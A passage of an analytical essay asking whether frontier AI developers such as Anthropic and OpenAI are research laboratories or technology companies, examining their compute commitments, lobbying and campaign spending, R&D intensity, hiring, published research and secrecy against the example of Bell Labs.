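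Governments can also withdraw funding. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a bigger accelerator than CERN's, after spending about $2 billion and digging many kilometres of tunnel in Texas. But the physicists who had planned to use it did not owe anyone for the remaining years of construction.

### If sales fall short

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. In June 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, a little over 1% of its November commitments. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Even if they stay, competition could reduce Anthropic's revenue by forcing it to charge less per token.

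A rough calculation gives a sense of how much room it has. Anthropic had about $131 billion before its public offering and raised $117.6 billion in November, so it has about $249 billion of cash. Its adjusted costs other than compute were running at about $18.5 billion a year in the third quarter. To pay everything it expects to incur between October 2026 and the end of 2030, a period of 4.25 years, it needs average yearly revenue of

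$18.5 billion + ($451.6 billion − $249 billion) / 4.25 = about $66 billion.

That is slightly below Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion and about 18% below its October run-rate. Anthropic could therefore stop growing and still just about pay its bills until 2031. This assumes that its other costs stay flat and that it pays no tax or interest, which is optimistic. It also assumes that Anthropic keeps every contract it could cancel, including SpaceX's, which is pessimistic. Anthropic would reach 2031 with almost no cash and another $449 billion to pay, leaving it in a poor position to build better models.

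At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two opposite risks in buying computing capacity, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic buys too little, its customers will go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. This rule is sensible if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic has unusually little history to base them on. It has signed most of its computing commitments since the conference, and outsiders can't check whether it still follows the rule.

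Some of Anthropic's contracts fit a cautious plan. The company tries to secure buildings early and order the chips for them later, when it knows more about demand. It also offers business customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts, which passes part of the risk to them.

If OpenAI spends Bernstein's $614 billion evenly from 2026 to 2030, it will pay about $123 billion a year, or three times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Altman said in November 2025 that revenue would grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He also said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it got things badly wrong.

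Other companies would share the losses. If a developer can't pay, its supplier is left with expensive chips and has to find someone else to rent them. 杨 reports that Bernstein thinks the large cloud providers face little danger in the near term. It worries more about specialist suppliers that borrow at high rates and need steady rent, especially once computing capacity is no longer scarce.

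## Lobbying and campaign spending

Sawyer's second test is whether a company hires "armies of lobbyists" to control how governments regulate its work. OpenAI reported spending $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic reported $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item citing the Financial Times. Both sums were company records, but Meta spent more than either in the third quarter alone. Much larger sums have gone into election campaigns, some from Anthropic itself and some from OpenAI's president and investors.

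### What a lobbying report contains

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every three months what they spent, which subjects they raised and who lobbied for them. The spending figure covers staff pay for time spent lobbying, supporting research, and fees to outside lobbying firms. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying for that client, so a chief executive who lobbies in Washington a few times a year isn't listed.

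Federal lobbying figures exclude public relations, advertising and campaign donations, which are reported separately to the Federal Election Commission. They also exclude what companies spend on state and local politics (Fortune, 2026), which is a serious gap because states have passed most of America's AI laws. Trade associations file under their own names. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, includes them and gives a total of $20 million for eleven technology companies and their associations in the first quarter of 2026.

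Published lobbying totals for the same company often differ. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include outside firms' fees in its figure, and the firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two counts the money twice. This probably explains why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, while the company's own report, listed by Legilist, gives $1.01 million. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports, gives a total of $3.92 million for Anthropic's in-house lobbying instead of the correct $3.01 million. Its total matches the company's reports only if one quarter is counted twice, once from the original report and again from the amended one.

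The European Union's Transparency Register requires less detail. Organisations report one spending estimate a year, usually as a range such as €100,000 to €199,999, and the full-time equivalent of their lobbying staff. Meta has recently declared about €10 million a year. Some member states also keep registers, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary joined Germany's in April 2024, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Changes in a company's lobbying are easier to track in the American reports, which give spending figures every quarter.

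### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

Anthropic began lobbying through outside firms in March 2023, and OpenAI started that November. The table compares their spending with Facebook's in its first four years of lobbying. Anthropic's figures come from the Washington Examiner, Legilist and Digi.no. OpenAI's come from Digi.no and an unofficial dossier, Ithildin, and its figure for the last quarter of 2025 was calculated by subtraction. Facebook's figures come from its own reports and have been converted into 2026 dollars.

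| Year of lobbying | Anthropic, $ millions | OpenAI, $ millions | Facebook, $ millions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.21 (2023) | 0.26 (late 2023) | 0.3 (2009) |
| Second | 0.72 (2024) | 1.76 (2024) | 0.5 (2010) |
| Third | 3.13 (2025) | 2.99 (2025) | 2.0 (2011) |
| Fourth | 3.53 (first half of 2026) | 2.22 (first half of 2026) | 5.5 (2012) |

Both developers increased their lobbying somewhat faster than Facebook did. If Anthropic spends as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will spend about 30% more in its fourth year of lobbying than Facebook did in its own.

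OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's numbers imply $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to only $4.42 million, so POGO very likely includes outside firms' fees as well. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures also rose by 23%, the two spent roughly $3.9 million in the third quarter and $9.7 million over the first nine months of the year.

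Federal decisions had begun to affect the two companies directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline for a time, and the government delayed OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic had spent the first quarter in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology. Some of the lobbying is about sales. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying report lists Defense Department procurement, and the Pentagon had given the company an agreement worth up to $200 million the year before.

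### Twenty-two cents per thousand dollars

Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026, divided by its revenue for the same months, comes to

$3.53 million / $16,286 million × $1,000 = about $0.22

for every $1,000 of revenue. Anthropic's compute cost as much as its half-year of lobbying roughly every 1.7 hours.

The next table applies the ratio to 2025. The larger companies' totals for that year come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures for Meta and Amazon come from Axios reporting, including *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Those for Google and Microsoft come from Digi.no, and Nvidia's comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

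| Company | 2025, $ millions | First half of 2026, $ millions | 2025 lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 26.29 | 13.1 | 13 cents |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 in the first quarter | 2.5 cents |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.10 | About 6.5 | 3.3 cents |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | About 5 | 3.1 cents |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 in the second quarter | 2.3 cents |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 3.53 | 68 cents |
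| OpenAI | 2.99 | 2.22 | About 23 cents |

Relative to their revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI spend much more on lobbying than the tech giants do, mostly because they are young. A company needs a few lobbyists as soon as Congress takes an interest in it, whatever its sales, so its lobbying spending is high relative to revenue at first and the ratio falls as revenue grows. Anthropic's ratio fell by two-thirds between 2025 and the first half of 2026, although its lobbying spending rose. Facebook spent about 27 cents on lobbying per $1,000 of revenue in 2009, when it was as old as Anthropic is now.

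The spending gap is still wide. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

### How many lobbyists make an army?

Issue One counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, or slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 of them and Meta 86. Teams of that size might fairly be called armies, so sawyer's description suits Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, but it is an exaggeration for OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two developers sawyer named. Legis1 lists four in-house lobbyists at each of them in the third quarter of 2025. Both also use outside firms, and one of Anthropic's, Fierce Government Relations, put six people on the account. When sawyer's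 post appeared in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending less than $1 million a quarter on lobbying.

The small teams are well connected. All eight lobbyists named in Anthropic's own reports from 2024 to early 2026 had worked in Congress or for the federal government. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Most work for companies that use AI or worry about it, so not all of them side with the developers.

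### Campaign money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and each includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future is a network that supports candidates who want lighter regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on election filings, shows that its super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on races. The network claimed a total of over $140 million by April 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The difference may consist of pledges and money that went to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

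Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs, supports candidates who want safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026) and sent another $20 million in late July. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The July gift must have brought its total above $100 million, so Anthropic supplied at most about 40%. The sources of most of the rest are not public. Public First Action's super PACs spent $23.3 million on races, according to Citation Needed.

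The main donations look like this:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's |
| Anthropic staff | Various groups and candidates | $5.3 million | Their own, including $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Their own |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $50 million | Their own |
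| Meta | Two of its own committees | $65 million | The company's |

The Anthropic figures come from Transformer, a publication that tracks AI companies' political donations. The Meta figure comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which describes both of those committees as dormant.

Neither tracker lists a donation from OpenAI itself to Leading the Future. Some totals group individual gifts by employer, which can make Brockman's money look like the company's. Apart from Brockman's, the donations from OpenAI's staff in Transformer's list total only about $100,000, nearly all of it for Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two candidates who had written state AI safety laws. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Bores. OpenAI does pay for some political activity in its own name. A California filing from January 2026 names it as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI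 Coalition, a state committee (OpenAI, 2026).

Bores ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Bores lost, although groups on Anthropic's side spent about $10 million on the race. The two sides together spent about $18 million, three times what OpenAI and Anthropic reported for lobbying in half a year.

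Anthropic's $40 million is more than eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and about five times all the lobbying spending it had reported up to then. It equals $1.20 for every $1,000 of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The money may not all count as campaign spending, because CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its first $20 million to public education. But a group that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections, so the restriction probably matters less than it sounds.

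Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Only employees contribute to it, and federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). It had given candidates $198,250 by 1 December, according to Transformer, a tiny sum compared with the super PACs' money.

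### What the companies ask for

The developers disagree mainly over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but dropped it at the last minute. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Bloomberg Government.

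Tech Oversight, an advocacy group hostile to the large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the supporters of blanket preemption. Leading the Future also campaigns for a single federal framework. Supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow everyone down and hurt start-ups most, because they have the fewest lawyers. Opponents reply that a federal law could remove state protections without replacing them with anything comparable.

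Anthropic has sided with the opponents, with a qualification. It said Public First Action opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted by the NPR station WYSU, 2026). A strong enough federal law would presumably provide those safeguards, so Anthropic and OpenAI disagree more about what a national standard should contain than about whether to have one. Molly White, an independent researcher, told WYSU that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the companies.

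The companies' other requests are fairly ordinary. Anthropic has lobbied for export controls, faster permits for data centres and more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops tests for AI systems. OpenAI has sought lenient copyright rules for training data and government support for infrastructure. Meta's lobbyists work on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI.

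By October 2026, there was money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. By their own accounts, Leading the Future had raised over $140 million and Public First Action over $80 million, before Anthropic's second gift. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was a fair description of 2025.

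### Would safety rules shut out rivals?

Anthropic's critics say the company wants regulation for its own protection. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against the company in October 2025.

The economics behind the charge are sound. Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, testers and paperwork however much it sells, so the cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would pay 10%.

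Anthropic replies that the rules it supports exempt small companies. It endorsed California's SB 53, the 2025 law that Wiener wrote, which makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would require little or nothing of the start-up in the example. Amodei has also argued that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups, since many are its customers.

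This answers the charge for SB 53, but not for every rule Anthropic might support. A revenue threshold protects small start-ups but not mid-sized developers just above it, the rivals most likely to catch up. Rules that require government approval before a release would favour companies with enough money to wait. Export controls on chips, whatever their merits for national security, directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. However, regulation has not reliably protected Anthropic, whose own models went offline in June because of export controls.

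Companies that oppose safety rules also have a financial interest, because they would save the cost of complying. A company's motive is therefore poor evidence for or against a rule. It is more useful to ask whom the rule covers, what complying costs them, and whether a smaller competitor could comply.

### Universities, Los Alamos and AT&T

The institutions that own research laboratories also lobby. American universities file the same quarterly lobbying reports as Meta. Harvard spent roughly $600,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, mainly on research funding, student aid and endowment taxes. That was about 9 cents per $1,000 of its income, a higher ratio than Amazon's or Google's. Lobbying alone therefore can't distinguish a company from a laboratory. Universities lobby more for money than companies do, and less to shape the rules for a product they sell, although their lobbying on the endowment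 tax is plainly self-interested.

Government laboratories work under tighter limits. The contractors that run Los Alamos and similar sites may not charge the government for lobbying it, though their parent companies can lobby with their own money. In 2015 the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia National Laboratories paid $4.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle allegations that it had used federal funds to lobby for a renewal of its contract.

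While AT&T owned Bell Labs, it lobbied hard for the kind of rule that Anthropic's critics suspect Anthropic of wanting. New companies had begun to sell long-distance lines and telephone equipment in the 1970s. In 1976, AT&T and smaller telephone companies promoted the Consumer Communications Reform Act, soon called the Bell Bill. It would have made it much harder for the regulator to license competing long-distance carriers. AT&T argued that competitors would take the profitable routes and leave ordinary households with higher bills. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored versions of the bill, but it never passed.

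As a famous laboratory, Bell Labs was one of AT&T's best arguments for its monopoly. The Labs' president and the Defense Department had both cited it as a reason not to break up the company.

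## How much of the work is still research

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly one and a half times its revenue. By comparison, AT&T spent about 2% of its revenue on Bell Labs in 1975. Few companies with billions in sales have ever spent so much on research relative to their size. This spending is the best evidence for still calling OpenAI a lab.

### Research intensity

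The table gives each company's research intensity, which is research and development (R&D) spending divided by revenue, and R&D as a share of operating costs. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its audited accounts, which Zitron obtained and had the Financial Times check (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). The quarterly figures come from a Chinese news report citing The Information (龙, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, 2026). Those for Meta and Amazon come from the companies' own reports.

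| Company and period | R&D, $ billions | Revenue, $ billions | Research intensity | R&D as a share of operating costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 211% | 63% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 147% | 56% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 151% | 57% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | Below 34.5 | 33.2 | Below 104% | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 | 57 | 201 | 29% | 49% |
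| Amazon, 2025 | About 108 | 717 | 15% | 17% |

Anthropic's row shows only an upper limit, because its largest cost, compute and infrastructure, covers both research and serving customers. Sacra puts that cost at $18.8 billion for the nine months, or 57% of revenue, down from 172% a year earlier. Anthropic's operating costs totaled $34.5 billion, so its research intensity would be at most 104%, if all of that spending were on research. If, for illustration, half of the compute cost were for research, that alone would be 28% of revenue, about the same as Meta's whole ratio, before adding researchers' pay. Anthropic therefore probably falls between Meta and OpenAI.

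A high ratio can also mean that a company doesn't sell much yet. A start-up with ten researchers and one customer would have a higher ratio than any company in the table. The last column avoids this problem, and OpenAI and Meta are nearly equal there. OpenAI's ratio is five times Meta's mostly because OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Age explains less of the difference. Facebook spent 27% of its revenue on research and development in 2015 and Amazon spent 5% in 2005, when each was about as old as OpenAI is now.

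The bigger difficulty is that companies usually report research and development as one sum. US accounting rules define research as a search for new knowledge that might lead to a product, and development as turning knowledge into a design for a new or better product. Meta's $57 billion includes the pay of engineers who improve Instagram. Amazon's line, called "technology and infrastructure", includes the cost of running some of its computers. OpenAI's $19.18 billion for 2025 includes the cost of training the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of that to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training.

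OpenAI's accounts also show it becoming more of a sales organisation. Spending on sales and marketing rose fivefold, from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025, while research and development spending rose about two and a half times.

### Experiments, training runs and customers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024, which brought research and training together to $5 billion.

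Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released. For the most expensive of them, GPT-4.5, it used

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour.

Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 × (122 × 24) × $2.12 = about $390 million.

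Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that all the released models accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | $ billions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs of released models | About 0.5 | 7% |
| Experiments, generated training data, unreleased models and other R&D | About 4.5 | 66% |
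| Serving customers | 1.8 | 26% |

About two-thirds of the compute went to experiments. Excluding the final training runs from OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending would lower its research intensity only from 211% to about 198%. But most of those experiments were presumably aimed at the next model OpenAI would sell. Epoch's figures can't be used to separate research from product development, and some work is both. For example, an engineer who trains twenty small models to find the best mix of data for a large one is both running scientific experiments and developing a product.

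The estimate has other weaknesses. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of the year are a forecast. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But Denain and Wu found the same basic pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of that compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although each company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did.

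According to accounts that Zitron obtained, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion under the cost of serving customers. The research figure is higher than the roughly $9 billion of research compute that Epoch AI had taken from OpenAI's projections. Research made up 64% of the two payments, compared with about 74% of compute in 2024. The payments are an imperfect measure of compute spending, because OpenAI also bought compute from other suppliers in 2025 and the $6.05 billion may include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales. Still, a smaller research share is what one would expect of a company whose revenue more than tripled.

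No comparable split exists for Anthropic in 2026, only the total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Whom the companies are hiring

Job advertisements give a less flattering picture of the research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the open positions at the leading developers in early March 2026.

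| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |

Sales was the largest category at both companies. OpenAI listed 21 openings in chip development, 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall, including roughly 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* counted 7 research openings at OpenAI, compared with 31 in product engineering.

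These counts measure where a company wants to grow and are a poor guide to its existing staff. A research group that is already full doesn't advertise, and a developer may approach well-known researchers privately. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or none. A research laboratory with a new product would presumably also hire many salespeople at once, because it would start with none, but by 2026 both companies already had sales staff.

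Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's sales staff sell Gemini. Bell Labs similarly left selling to the rest of AT&T.

Job titles make it even harder to separate research from product engineering. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* advertises a research job on a team that "creates the frontier agents OpenAI ships to the world". The person hired would run experiments whose results would go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so the job could reasonably count as either.

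### Proofs without a product

Some of the developers' work has no obvious buyer. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis from 1991. Spreading waves can pile up at one point for an instant, and the conjecture roughly limits how much of this focusing can persist on average over a stretch of time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle so that it points in every direction, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October and the next day wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

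A month later OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. The first concerns linear programming, which means finding numbers *x* that

maximise *c* · *x*, subject to *Ax* ≤ *b*.

Airlines use linear programming to assign crews, and refineries use it to blend fuel. The efficient methods known before 2026 needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. OpenAI's algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning its step count depends only on the number of variables and constraints and grows no faster than a fixed power of that number.

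The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints of a linear programme enclose a many-sided solid, and the conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two of its corners. OpenAI's models showed that the shortest path can be far longer. This is a theoretical setback for the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programmes, because it moves from corner to corner along the edges.

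This is excellent research by any academic standard. Bell Labs supported mathematics for similar reasons, without tying it to a particular product. OpenAI does benefit commercially from the proofs, since they are excellent advertising for its models, and developers train models to reason partly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. A faster algorithm for linear programming might eventually be worth money too, although methods with good theoretical guarantees are often slow in practice.

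Some of Anthropic's smaller projects are also still research. In November 2026 it released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer prove cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic has no plans to use it, according to Sacra. At the company's life-sciences laboratory, about 950 copies of Claude searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. The search used 210 million tokens, which would have cost at most $10,500 at Anthropic's price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. The laboratory also tests tools that Anthropic hopes to sell to drug companies, so its work is partly commercial.

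### Eighteen months

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. A researcher might look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model reads about a certain city, then strengthen that pattern and see how the model's answers change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published interpretability research. For years the field's most ambitious goal was to explain fully how a neural network reaches its answers, which is about as close as these companies come to basic science.

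On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would favour safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn towards practical results a year earlier.

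Eighteen months is a short horizon for a research laboratory. AT&T first put transistors into its telephone network in 1952, nearly five years after Bell Labs invented them. But Anthropic's team wants its work to improve safety rather than earn revenue. If much more capable models arrive in two years, a method that takes five to develop may come too late to help with them.

### From papers to secrets

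In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI still disclosed the model's size (175 billion adjustable numbers), the sources of its training text and the amount of computing used to train it. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all of these, along with the training method, citing both competition and safety.

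Google DeepMind began restricting publication later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from current and former researchers, that "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo and that staff faced a tougher internal review before publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also became less open. DeepMind released the code with the main paper in 2021, but published the paper on the next version in May 2024 without the code. Scientists protested, and Google DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use.

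Anthropic wrote in March 2023, the month it launched Claude, that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. This is a safety argument, and Anthropic's founders had worried about safety for years. But a company selling a model would also have a commercial reason to withhold such work, so the decision not to publish can't by itself show which motive matters more.

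The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the drop is because the project changed its questions and the list of companies. But in August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, and all three companies still publish a good deal about safety.

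Epoch's compute figures help to explain developers' secrecy about their research. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, a competitor who already knew what worked could, in principle, copy the result for about a tenth of the cost. A detailed paper would reveal what the developer spent most of that money to learn. Secrecy protects this knowledge only partly, because anyone who buys access to a model can study its answers. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

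Developers now hold back particular results too. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to information about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found and reported to the American government. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

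OpenAI took only eight days to publish its local smoothing proof. The proof doesn't help a competitor build a better model, but the training method behind the model that found it would.

### Bell Labs kept secrets too

Bell Labs took longer than that to announce its most famous invention, the transistor. Its physicists had a working device in December 1947, and the Labs made it public on 30 June 1948. During those six months, the same length as Google DeepMind's reported embargo, lawyers prepared patent applications while the physicists tried to understand the device. *Crystal Fire* (1997), a history by Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson, describes the worry at the Labs that the armed forces would classify the transistor when they saw it.

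Military secrecy also delayed publication of the mathematics. Claude Shannon completed a confidential report on the theory of cryptography at Bell Labs in 1945, and a version became public only in 1949. The cryptographic findings of 2026 may well be kept confidential at first and published later.

After the delay, however, Bell Labs disclosed far more than AI developers do. The physicists described the transistor in the *Physical Review*, an ordinary scientific journal. In April 1952 the Labs taught about forty companies how to make transistors, charging each $25,000, which counted towards future royalties. The course notes became a manual for the new industry.

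Patents made it easier for AT&T to be this open. An inventor who wants a patent has to explain the invention publicly, and in return can sue anyone who uses it without permission. AT&T could therefore publish and still collect royalties, at least until the consent decree of 1956 made it license its existing patents for free. Its telephone monopoly protected its main income either way. A patent on a training method is worth less, because a competitor can use the method inside its own data centre, where the inventor will probably never see it. OpenAI and Anthropic also have no monopoly to protect their income, which leaves secrecy, and that would tempt any laboratory in their position.

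### When the result is the product

At Bell Labs, physicists published research, and other AT&T companies turned it into services for paying subscribers. At a frontier AI developer, researchers study a newly trained model to learn whether their ideas worked, and customers pay to use the same model, sometimes within weeks. The cost of training it is therefore both a research expense and a product expense, and any division between the two is partly a matter of convention.

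Even the distinction between training a model and running it is becoming less clear. When developers train a model on scored tasks, it has to attempt each task many times, so much of that training consists of running the model. Researchers also now use the finished product to do their research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. When an agent writes code for an experiment, the chips do the same work they do for a paying customer, but the purpose is research.

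Anthropic has made this overlap part of its business plan. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as saying that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI do the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading, Anthropic intends to stay in business through research, and Claude, the product it sells, does a growing share of that research. The public purpose stated in the filing is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", with no mention of producing knowledge for its own sake.

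Researchers and customers also compete for the same chips, whereas a physicist at Bell Labs could run an experiment without interrupting telephone service. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute, and it was so short of capacity that it rented more at a premium. At that average rate, an experiment that takes $1 million of compute away from paying customers costs the company about $1.7 million in sales. The true figure is probably higher, because the average includes compute already going to research.

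## Whether the figures show that these companies are not laboratories

Sawyer's case against the word "lab" has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Laboratories don't have mass-market products, armies of lobbyists, competing investors or capital projects worth many billions.
2. The frontier AI developers have all of these.
3. So the developers are technology companies that contain laboratories.

The second premise is better supported than the first. It is mostly true of OpenAI and partly true of Anthropic, which has the revenue and the investors but owns few data centres and publishes no user count. It is true of Google DeepMind only if Alphabet's products, lobbyists and spending count as DeepMind's own.

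### A generalisation with exceptions

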